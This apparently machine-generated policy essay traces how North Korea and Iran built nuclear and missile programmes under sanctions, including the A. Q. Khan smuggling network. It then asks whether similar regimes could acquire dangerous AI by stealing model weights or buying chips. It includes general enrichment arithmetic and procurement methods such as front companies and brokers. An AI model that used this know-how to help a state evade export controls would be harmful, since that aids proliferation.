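# How North Korea and Iran acquired nuclear and missile technology, and whether similar regimes could acquire dangerous AI the same way

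## The two weapons programmes and the sanctions against them

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, is a one-party state that the Kim family has ruled since 1948. Iran has been an Islamic republic since its 1979 revolution. Both have spent decades working on nuclear and missile technology despite opposition from the United States and, since 2006, the UN Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and now has perhaps 60 warheads, along with missiles that can reach the United States. Iran has a large missile force and by June 2025 had enriched uranium to nearly the level used in weapons. There is no public evidence that it has ever built a nuclear weapon, and it says its programme is peaceful. Analysts call Iran a threshold state, one that could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not.

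Judging whether a similar regime could acquire dangerous AI in the same way requires first knowing what North Korea and Iran obtained, when, and under what restrictions.

### Fissile material and missiles

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each machine changes the mixture only a little, so a plant links thousands of them in cascades, with each stage feeding the next. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapons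 mostly use about 90%.

Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes more work than all the enrichment that follows, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023). Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20%, a plant has to remove about 965 of the other atoms. To go from 20% to 90%, it has to remove only about 27 more, including only about 4 between 60% and 90%. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the pattern is the same.

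Plutonium barely exists in nature. A reactor produces it when neutrons strike the uranium-238 in its fuel, and a separate plant then extracts it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), rates this as easier than enrichment because it separates two chemical elements rather than two versions of the same element. But spent fuel is so radioactive that it must be handled remotely behind heavy shielding. A working reactor is also hard to hide from satellites, whereas a centrifuge hall fits inside an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel.

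Whichever route a country takes, the main constraint on building nuclear weapons is a lack of fissile material, according to the same organisation, and Iran's history supports this. In the late 1990s senior Iranian officials approved a secret project, the Amad Plan, to build five nuclear weapons by 2004. According to Iran Watch, the project's staff obtained foreign weapon designs and refined them, tested conventional explosives, practised casting and machining with substitute metals, and studied how to fit a warhead to a missile. They mainly lacked the uranium or plutonium. Iran had tried to buy some from a plant in Kazakhstan in 1992, but failed. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, quotes the director of central intelligence's 1996 testimony about the attempt.

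A nuclear force also needs a way to deliver its warheads. A ballistic missile burns its engines only in the first part of its flight, then coasts to a peak and falls back to earth. By the usual American convention, short-range missiles fly up to 1,000 km, medium-range missiles up to 3,000 km and intermediate-range missiles up to 5,500 km, and anything beyond that is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). From North Korea, these classes roughly correspond to South Korea, Japan, the American bases on Guam and the US mainland respectively. A longer-range missile has to fly faster, so it usually needs extra stages that separate cleanly in flight and a warhead casing that survives a much hotter re-entry. Liquid fuel gives more thrust, but solid-fuelled missiles are easier to maintain and move. The Shahab-3, the missile in the Amad Plan, has a medium range and can reach Israel.

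### North Korea

North Korea started with plutonium, using a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, that began operating in 1986. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the year before. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. A crisis over the programme in 1993 and 1994 ended in the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States under which North Korea would roll back the programme while the two countries normalised relations. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

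Five more tests followed, one in 2009, one in 2013, two in 2016 and one on 3 September 2017. Estimated yields rose over the series, and North Korea described the last device as a hydrogen bomb for an ICBM. It also fired its first two ICBMs in 2017, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) lists a larger liquid-fuelled model from 2022 and solid-fuelled models from 2023 and 2024. It also quotes a US intelligence assessment that North Korea has tested ICBMs able to reach the whole of the United States. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and could have 50 by 2035.

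In 2018, during diplomacy with the United States, North Korea announced an end to nuclear testing and dynamited the entrances to two test tunnels. Talks between its leader, Kim Jong Un, and President Trump broke down in 2019. By March 2022 the IAEA had seen work to restore the tunnels, though North Korea has not carried out a seventh test.

Nobody outside North Korea has counted its warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that in January 2026 the country had about 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90. Its estimates are based largely on the visible parts of a state's missile forces and on how much fissile material the state has probably made. The Congressional Research Service was still citing about 50 assembled warheads in October. *North Korea may already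 possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a much higher estimate from a think tank. The estimates probably differ mostly because of disagreement over how much uranium the centrifuge plants have enriched. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so that quantity is largely guesswork, and 60 is best read as the middle of a wide range.

Those plants grew quickly in 2026. In a report that became public in September, the IAEA identified a second enrichment building at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades on two floors. It also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been operating since January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). On 18 November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that North Korea was also extending the original Yongbyon plant. Builders had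 started the extension in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Straits Times's *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The agency infers this from satellite images and photographs in North Korean state media. Kim has also claimed rapid growth. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) quotes him as saying, on a visit in June, that capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years.

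VERTIC, a London research group that specialises in treaty verification, estimates that the three known enrichment plants could together make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, as reported by the International Panel on Fissile Materials in *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). This is an estimate of capacity, and photographs of a hall do not show how well the centrifuges in it run. It is still far more than North Korea's plutonium production. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) thought four to six kilograms a reasonable guess for the most recent batch from the ageing Yongbyon reactor. North Korea's weapons programme started with that reactor, but the growth of the arsenal now depends mostly on centrifuges.

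### Iran

Iran's programme is older and began openly, with Western help. The United States supplied a research reactor that started up in Tehran in 1967, Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and the Shah planned about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The revolution of 1979 stopped the work. The new government revived it in 1982. In 1985 it began a centrifuge programme, obtaining equipment and material from abroad and hiding the programme from the IAEA.

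In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. Both sites had possible civilian uses, and Iran has always said they were for civilian purposes, but it had not declared either one. Iran halted the Amad Plan in late 2003. In 2007 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003 but kept the option open. According to the IAEA, some research relevant to weapons, such as computer modelling of an implosion, continued until 2009.

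Iran, meanwhile, continued to enrich uranium openly. It announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to 3.6%, and it later reached 20%. By the summer of 2013 it had installed more than 18,000 first-generation centrifuges, and American officials estimated that it could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened that time to about a year. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. It also agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium no higher than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended most of their nuclear sanctions.

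President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, began to exceed them in 2019, and in January 2020 declared that it would no longer observe any of the limits on enrichment. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%.

The IAEA's last full picture dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) puts the whole stock of enriched uranium at that moment at 9,874.9 kg, most of it at 5% or below. Of this, 440.9 kg was at up to 60%. To convert such a figure into weapons, the agency has a yardstick, the "significant quantity": the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium the IAEA sets it at 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The sum then runs:

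440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

The stock of uranium enriched to 60% was enough for about ten weapons. News reports usually add "if enriched further", but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) published the objection that uranium at 60% can be used in a bomb as it is. Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued in *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* that about 40 kg of it is enough for a fairly compact bomb.

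The estimate of ten weapons is rough for other reasons too. The stock is enriched to "up to 60%", so it may contain slightly less uranium-235 than calculated. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, also warns against treating a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. A skilled designer might get more than ten weapons out of the stock, and a beginner fewer.

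A state can stockpile material without having decided to build a weapon. Israel and the United States justified their strikes by arguing that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). These positions are compatible, because Iran could have had little work left to do on a weapon without anyone doing that work. The agency has not been able to check the stock since the strikes. In March 2026 Grossi told reporters that almost half of the uranium enriched to 60% had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there (Reuters, 2026).

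If VERTIC is right, the same arithmetic means North Korea's plants could produce about 13 significant quantities in a year, more than Iran had built up in roughly four years of enriching to 60%.

### Sanctions

North Korea and Iran have both faced sanctions from the UN Security Council and the United States. The UN sanctions bind every member state, though each state enforces them itself. The US sanctions bind Americans, and the United States also uses "secondary sanctions" to threaten foreign firms and banks that deal with the target.

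| Date | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | US trade embargo after the Korean War breaks out | |
| 1979 | | US freezes Iranian assets after the seizure of its Tehran embassy |
| 1995 | US loosens some limits on trade and travel | US bans most trade and investment |
| 2006 | October: first UN sanctions (Resolution 1718) | December: first UN sanctions (Resolution 1737) |
| 2010–12 | | Wider UN sanctions (Resolution 1929), then US measures against the central bank and oil sales |
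| 2016–17 | UN bans most exports and caps oil imports; US adds secondary sanctions | January 2016: UN sanctions end under the nuclear deal |
| 2018 | | US sanctions return |
| 2024 | UN expert panel ends | |
| 2025 | | 28 September: UN sanctions return |

North Korea built the bomb under lighter sanctions than is often claimed. When the Yongbyon reactor started up, the country faced an embargo from the United States and some of its allies, but far from all of them. Wertz (2020), in *Understanding U.S. and International Sanctions on North Korea*, describes Japan as a major trading partner from the 1960s, and Western Europe as a source of advanced technology and industrial equipment in the 1970s, until North Korea defaulted on its debts. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after the first nuclear test, and for the next ten years they mainly covered arms, luxury goods, finance and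 dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses).

The Council imposed near-total restrictions in 2016 and 2017, as the programme was reaching its final tests. It banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood, among many other goods, and capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. These measures sharply reduced North Korea's exports. Trading partners reported $254 million of imports from the country in 2018, down from more than $3 billion two years earlier. By then, however, North Korea had carried out all six of its nuclear tests and had flown two types of ICBM. It has since expanded its programme under the heaviest sanctions, adding enrichment plants, warheads and solid-fuelled missiles.

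Iran acquired its centrifuge technology and began building Natanz before any UN sanctions existed. It accumulated its uranium enriched to 60% between 2021 and 2025, when American sanctions were in force but the UN's nuclear sanctions were not. Joint pressure was greatest between those two periods. The Congressional Research Service found evidence that sanctions and other pressure slowed the programme then, but they did not stop Iran from enriching uranium or installing more centrifuges.

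The prohibitions on North Korea remain in force, but enforcement has weakened. According to Wertz, governments differ widely in their will and technical ability to apply the rules. An independent UN Panel of Experts used to investigate violations and publish its findings, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, and the mandate expired at the end of April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, which has no authority from the Security Council.

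UN sanctions on Iran, by contrast, have returned. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal included a "snapback" procedure, which let a party to the deal restore the old UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the earlier resolutions, including their demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, took effect again on 28 September. Iran calls the procedure null and void and does not accept that the resolutions apply.

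### Terms for AI

A large AI model consists mainly of model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights slightly at each step to improve the model's outputs. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of AI chips, specialised processors. The United States restricts exports of the best of these chips. Running a finished model takes much less computation, or "compute", although the total grows with the number of users or copies. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable hardware can run a model without having trained it.

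## The argument from these two states to AI

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and his co-authors, examines how much harm fanatical movements could do in a world with very powerful AI. It defines fanatics as people who are certain they possess an infallible truth, see the world as a struggle between good people and hated enemies, and will use any means to win, including mass killing. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics score high on all three. A Nazi who doubted his own beliefs, to use the essay's example, might still change his mind.

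They base this worry on history. By their count, fanatical ideologies were a major driver of eight of the ten atrocities since 1800 with the most deliberate killing, though they say many of their classifications are uncertain. Among today's authoritarian states, they class only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. The three countries together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its GDP.

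Althaus and his co-authors think dogmatism handicaps such regimes, as do their small economies. They argue that it slows science and technology because a dogmatic regime rejects evidence that contradicts its beliefs. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Yet the same regime built the V-2 rocket, and Stalin's Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. Althaus and his co-authors explain these successes by arguing that a regime can exempt practical work from doctrine, so that its physicists can follow the evidence even if nobody else may. It can also steal technology from more open societies.

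Those exceptions make the claim hard to test, since almost any technical success by a fanatical regime could count as one or the other. North Korea and Iran are also harder cases than the essay's own examples, Germany and the Soviet Union, which were great industrial powers. The essay puts North Korea's GDP at about $30 billion, less than a nine-hundredth of the American figure. The two explanations also leave out much of what happened, such as the open American help that started Iran's programme.

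Althaus and his co-authors think it looks next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. The leading companies are mostly American, and liberal democracies account for roughly three-quarters of world GDP. But they also call theft a major concern, because autocracies with skilled hackers may be able to steal model weights. These two views are consistent because catching up requires training better models year after year, while using a stolen model requires one successful theft and enough hardware to run it.

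### The five premises

Althaus and his co-authors do not build a formal argument from nuclear weapons to AI. Such an argument needs five premises:

1. North Korea and Iran, two isolated and doctrinaire states, mastered demanding weapons technology.
2. Purchase through middlemen, help from other governments, theft and sustained priority explain how they did it.
3. A similar regime could get the inputs of AI, chiefly model weights, AI chips and skilled people, by comparable routes.
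4. The regime could run AI systems with those inputs and put them to use.
5. The result would be dangerous even if it stayed behind the frontier, the most capable AI models in existence at the time.

If all five are true, a regime like these two could acquire dangerous AI in much the way that they acquired their weapons technology.

"Mastered" means different things for the two countries. Both cases suggest that a state can obtain difficult technology under pressure, but only North Korea's suggests that it can finish a bomb, because Iran is a threshold state.

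North Korea and Iran were also picked because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how likely other regimes are to succeed. Iraq and Libya pursued nuclear weapons and never got them, and Afghanistan, the remaining state on the essay's list, has no comparable programme. Having a doctrine is not enough to get the weapons, and the reasons weapons projects fail matter as much as the reasons they succeed.

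The argument depends mainly on the explanation in premise 2. If the two programmes depended mainly on something with no counterpart in AI, such as a foreign supplier of complete machines or decades in which nobody attacked the sites, their record would be poor evidence about AI. A regime might also obtain dangerous AI by a route with no nuclear precedent, such as downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The conclusion would then be true, but the history of the two programmes would not have helped establish it.

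### How isolated the two states are

"Isolated" can mean that a country has almost no trade or contact with others, or that most other governments legally restrict what their firms may sell to it, buy from it or finance. The two often go together, but North Korea is isolated only in the second sense.

North Korea's trade with China came to $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). At that pace, the year's total will be about $3 billion, above the $2.79 billion of 2019, the last year before the pandemic. Recent visitors say Chinese smartphones and cars are common in Pyongyang. Official customs figures also leave out smuggling and money that North Koreans earn overseas. A lawmaker told reporters that South Korea's spy agency believes North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025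 despite the UN ban, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026).

North Korea lacks a choice of trading partners. South Korea's trade promotion agency put China's share of the country's recorded trade in 2025 at 98.2%, according to Nasz Dziennik's *W 2025 r. handel zagraniczny Korei Płn. wzrósł o 16 proc* (2026). Trade with all of Europe came to $8.2 million. The pattern is old. C4ADS, a Washington think tank, counted 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016 and concluded that the country was less isolated than it appeared, according to Fortune's *North Korea’s Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated*. But a few firms dominated, with ten Chinese importers handling 30% of the North Korean goods that China bought in 2016.

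North Korea is more dependent than cut off. Its dependence gives China leverage over it, at least in principle, but China has recently been moving closer to it. *Tungsten and eyelashes* (Ji, 2026) reports that President Xi made a state visit to Pyongyang in June 2026, aiming for cooperation on infrastructure, farming and technology. Kim was in Beijing in December. Having China as a partner could matter a great deal for AI, because China is the main rival to the United States in the field.

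Iran has never been as closed as North Korea. It negotiated over its nuclear programme with the United States, European governments, China and Russia for more than two decades. Its isolation is partly its own choice. In the Atlantic Council's *Is Iran an Ideological State?* (2024), Mahmood Sariolghalam wrote that Iran's leaders put security ahead of growth and avoided normal relations with Washington, partly because better relations would have strengthened their reformist rivals. Even so, he thought they did not want Iran to become another North Korea, with the economic restrictions that would bring.

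The dates weaken premise 1 further, because both states began the work long before the first UN sanctions, when they could still deal with much of the world. A sanctioned regime that set out to build advanced AI today would face export controls on the best chips from the start.

### Doctrine or survival

Both countries are ideological in the sense that an official doctrine justifies the ruler's power and nobody may openly organise against it. North Korea's doctrine is Juche, usually translated as self-reliance. Iran's is rule by a senior cleric, the supreme leader, under a theory that Ayatollah Khomeini published in 1970. "Doctrinaire" needs to mean only this in premise 1, and in this sense the premise is true.

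Fanaticism, as Althaus et al. define it, also requires that the rulers believe the doctrine and act on it even when doing so seriously reduces their own safety or power. Whether Iran's leaders do so has long been disputed.

Sariolghalam argues that ideology drove Iran's foreign policy only in the first decade after the revolution, and that survival has driven it since Khomeini's death in 1989. The war with Iraq in the 1980s convinced the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, that Iran was dangerously weak. In the mid-1990s the leadership settled on a strategy of deterrence based on missiles, a nuclear programme and allied militias abroad. Khomeini had already supplied the justification. He declared in 1981 that protecting the Islamic Republic came above all else, and later ruled that the needs of the state could override religious law. Vali Nasr, a historian of Iranian strategy,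 reaches a similar view in a book reviewed in CISS's *Iran's Grand Strategy*. He argues that Iran's leaders calculate from historical experience, and that Western governments have misread them by looking for religious motives.

Jaffery and Pervez (2026), in *Heterarchic Strategic Culture and the Resilience of Iran's Nuclear Program*, give belief a larger role. They ask why the programme outlasted sanctions, sabotage, assassinations and many changes of government, which survival alone does not easily explain. They argue that Iran's clerics, officers, presidents and nuclear experts disagree about policy but share certain norms, including resistance to foreign powers, a sense of historical victimhood and pride in technological self-sufficiency. Because these norms are widely shared, the programme does not depend on any one person. But Jaffery and Pervez also say that politicians use the norms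 to justify what they already want, which weakens the explanation because it is hard to tell whether a belief caused a policy or was only used to justify it. They also apply the theory from 1957 onwards, before Islamic rule began, so whatever it explains cannot be due to Islamic rule alone.

Nuclear weapons are an unusually good test, because Iran's stated doctrine forbids them. Ali Khamenei, supreme leader from 1989, issued a fatwa, a ruling on religious law, which Iranian officials cited for years as proof that the country would never build a bomb. *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, still presented it as a matter of Quranic principle. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the government, calls it a narrow ban on using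 such weapons that Tehran misrepresented as a ban on having them. The Amad Plan, Iran's earlier weapons project, also shows that religious objections did not always stop the work.

Since then Israel and the United States have fought two wars against Iran, in 2025 and 2026, and killed Khamenei in the second. A growing number of Iranian clerics and officials now want to drop the ban, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which cites New York Times reporting. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, publicly called a review of military doctrine and of Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). No policy change had been announced by then, and President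 Masoud Pezeshkian still supported a peaceful programme.

The religious ban on nuclear weapons lost support after two military defeats, which suggests that it depended on circumstances. Iran's earlier restraint fits the same reading. In 2024 Sariolghalam expected Iran to stop short of a weapon because building one would invite an attack, and that reason lost much of its force once the attacks came anyway. The leaders' desire to stay in power does less to explain why they accepted such heavy losses from the nuclear programme. The programme cost about $50 billion, by one estimate that Sariolghalam cites, and it also brought sanctions and finally war. The analyst Mohammad Ali Shabani told the New York Times that Iranians had "paid for a bomb they didn't have". Leaders who cared only about staying in power might have traded the programme away on better terms, or built a weapon. Pride and resistance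 help to explain why they did neither for so long, although miscalculation could too.

North Korea offers no such test, because a regime that feared invasion would want its own bomb, and so would one that sincerely believed in self-reliance. American intelligence agencies lean towards survival as the explanation but do not rule out other motives. In their 2025 assessment, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korean leader has ‘no intention’ of negotiating away nuclear weapons* (2025), they wrote that Kim sees the weapons as a "guarantor of regime security and national pride". The regime has certainly compromised on Juche's principle of self-reliance in other areas, since it does nearly all of its trade with one neighbour.

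The dispute affects the last two premises most. Rulers who mainly want to survive have good reason to leave their engineers alone, and would probably want AI for surveillance, income and defence. Other states could still deter them. Rulers who acted on doctrine might take risks whatever other states threatened, but they might also weaken their own AI by imposing doctrine on it. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that fanatics who insist on AI that shares their worldview could lose out to rivals whose AI is built to find the truth. The most worrying regime would combine doctrinaire aims with practical engineers. Althaus and his co-authors note that this combination has existed before, in regimes that kept technical work free of doctrine.

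### The frontier and the dangerous threshold

When Althaus and his co-authors call it next to impossible for these regimes to catch up, they mean catching up with the frontier. The frontier moves whenever a developer builds a better model, so staying there takes continuous spending on chips, staff and research. A dangerous threshold is a level of ability at which AI makes some serious harm practical, for example by letting a small team carry out cyberattacks that used to need a large one. Each kind of harm may have its own threshold.

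A regime far behind the frontier can still acquire dangerous AI. If a sanctioned state stays a fixed number of years behind the best models, it reaches a dangerous level of capability the same number of years after they do. A longer lag gives everyone else more time to prepare, but the state still reaches that level unless its progress stalls first. Theft could shorten the lag suddenly, but the stolen model would become outdated, because a copy of the weights does not include the means to train the next model.

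Nuclear weapons show how much the difference between matching the leading country and reaching a threshold can matter. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, and North Korea tested its first in 2006, 61 years later. North Korea never came near the American arsenal in size or quality, but it didn't need to, because even a few warheads that might reach a city make attacking the country far more dangerous. By June 2025 Iran had enough uranium to pass a lower threshold, short of having a bomb.

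The comparison is weaker where defence is possible. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city today, but an AI model that could break into most computer networks when it was built might achieve little a few years later if defenders had used better models to find and repair the weaknesses. For harms of that kind, the capability needed to cause them rises over time, and whether a trailing state ever reaches that threshold may depend on how far behind it is.

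## Buying through front companies and middlemen

North Korea and Iran both bought important parts of their nuclear and missile programmes abroad, which is normal for such programmes. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) reports that roughly two dozen countries had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and that almost all of them relied heavily on foreign supplies.

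Much of the trade in equipment that a weapons program could use is legal. A university can buy a vacuum pump or a mass spectrometer (an instrument that sorts atoms by weight), even though an enrichment plant needs both. Illicit procurement means buying controlled goods while hiding the real buyer or purpose. Albright and colleagues count a nuclear deal as illicit if it breaks international law or lacks the permission of any state that the goods leave, cross or enter. In foreign assistance, by contrast, the supplying government approves the transfer. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards because officials sometimes secretly allow deals that they publicly forbid.

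### How an order travels

A weapons institute lists the goods it needs, and a procurement office in the same country divides the buying among trading companies. Some of these are front companies, whose stated business hides their real customer. They often hire a broker abroad, who places the order as if for a civilian buyer. Shipping firms carry the goods through a third country, typically one with weak export controls, and banks handle the payments.

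Many of the people involved do not know they are helping a weapons program. A Malaysian company made thousands of centrifuge parts for the best-known nuclear smuggling network, run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The company's representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

A disguised order can be detected at any of these points. A manufacturer may notice that a product does not suit the customer's business, a customs officer may open a crate, or a bank may query a payment. Governments can also compare orders placed with different firms. One purchase of magnets is weak evidence of a centrifuge program, but a country that is also seeking special steel and high-speed motor controls may be building centrifuges.

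In 2003 Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in South Africa, obtained 66 spark gaps from an American manufacturer and sent them to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. Spark gaps are electrical switches that can help set off certain nuclear weapons. US officials had heard about the deal and persuaded the manufacturer to disable the switches before shipping them. But Karni did get three oscilloscopes to Pakistan, which can record data from weapons tests, according to Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*. Court cases like this show in detail how the trade works, but not what share of orders gets through, because the successful ones rarely reach a court.

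### The Khan network

Khan trained as a metallurgist in Europe. In 1972 he joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo without clearance. In 1974 his employer gave him German centrifuge designs to translate into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of about a hundred suppliers. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him in the company.

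The list of suppliers was nearly as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan did not have the industry to make everything in them. Two Dutch companies sold it 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the spinning parts of centrifuges. Dutch officials asked the companies not to, but had no export ban they could use to stop the sale. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, but its plant at Kahuta was not fully working until 1984.

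By then Pakistan was moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the faster P-2, and Khan had P-1 parts to spare. He reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed and selling the rest through the contacts that had supplied him. Western intelligence agencies had tracked his purchases for years but apparently missed when he started selling.

His first known customer was Iran. In 1987 three Iranian officials met a Sri Lankan businessman and a German in Dubai, according to a Washington Post account that Lewis summarised in *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005). The details of the offer come from the IAEA, whose reports Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, sent to the Security Council with his *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006). In January 2005 Iran showed inspectors a single handwritten page, which it called the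 only surviving record of the offer. The page listed:

- a disassembled centrifuge, with drawings and specifications for making more
- drawings and calculations for a complete plant
- materials for 2,000 centrifuges
- vacuum and electrical equipment, and a full set of workshop equipment
- equipment for turning uranium back into metal and casting it.

Iran told the IAEA that it had taken only part of this offer. It said the network had delivered drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges, and that Iran had bought several of the other items directly from their manufacturers or other suppliers. The papers it later showed inspectors also included a layout for a small plant of 2,000 centrifuges.

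In a second deal in the mid-1990s, Iran acquired parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and drawings of the P-2. Iran could produce no records of the meetings that led to the deal, and its account conflicted with those of the network's members. According to Laufer, Khan's chief lieutenant, B. S. A. Tahir, told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for P-2 components. Iran maintained that it had received only drawings of the P-2.

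The network also gave Iran a 15-page document that was more clearly connected to weapons. It described how to convert small amounts of uranium gas to metal and cast it into hemispheres, which the IAEA linked to making weapon components. The document lacked the dimensions a machinist would need, and Iran said it had never asked for it. The document proves that the sellers were willing to help with a bomb, but not that Iran, which is not known to have built one, used the instructions.

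Parts for 500 centrifuges would cover less than 3% of the 18,000 or more first-generation machines Iran had installed by 2013, so Iran had to make or buy nearly all its parts some other way. The network's main contribution was a working design, with components to copy and a plan for connecting the machines. That probably saved Iran years of development, although nobody can say how many.

### How the network came to light

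Dutch intelligence had suspected Khan since the early 1970s. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had never properly received the summons.

The investigation of Iran's programme exposed A. Q. Khan's sales. After an exile group revealed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002, inspectors asked to visit a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005) recounts that the workshop had been Iran's main site for developing and testing the P-1 centrifuge, though Iran described it as a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. Iran removed equipment, moved interior walls and refused to let inspectors take samples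 until August 2003, but they still found enriched uranium there.

Elsewhere in Iran, inspectors found particles of uranium enriched well beyond the level Iran had admitted to producing. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported parts, and by late 2004 the IAEA thought the evidence tended to support that explanation. Traces like these are unusually good evidence because they survive even when a government destroys the paperwork. They can show that a part had been in contact with enriched uranium before it reached Iran, but not who sold the part or who approved the sale.

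In October 2003 Western governments stopped the German cargo ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya, another of the network's customers, and found parts for 1,000 centrifuges. They missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 and told the IAEA what it had bought. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him soon afterwards, but the government kept him under house arrest.

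According to Breivik and Toft, about fifteen people in eight countries had faced charges by early 2007, and sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan had questioned around twenty people and prosecuted none.

If senior Pakistani officials approved Khan's sales, the sales were foreign assistance rather than illicit procurement. Khan said he had acted without authorisation, Pakistan's government agreed, and the United States said it had no evidence to the contrary. But Pakistan traded missile technology with North Korea, and military staff from Khan's laboratory went there with him. In 1999 the government also advertised nuclear equipment for export, including gas centrifuges. Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question Khan.

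North Korea's purchases are harder to document than Iran's. Khan admitted selling North Korea enrichment technology, but North Korea denies having bought any. Some evidence does not depend on his word. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted a large cargo of strong aluminium tubes bound for North Korea. The tubes' dimensions suited the outer casing of a P-2 centrifuge.

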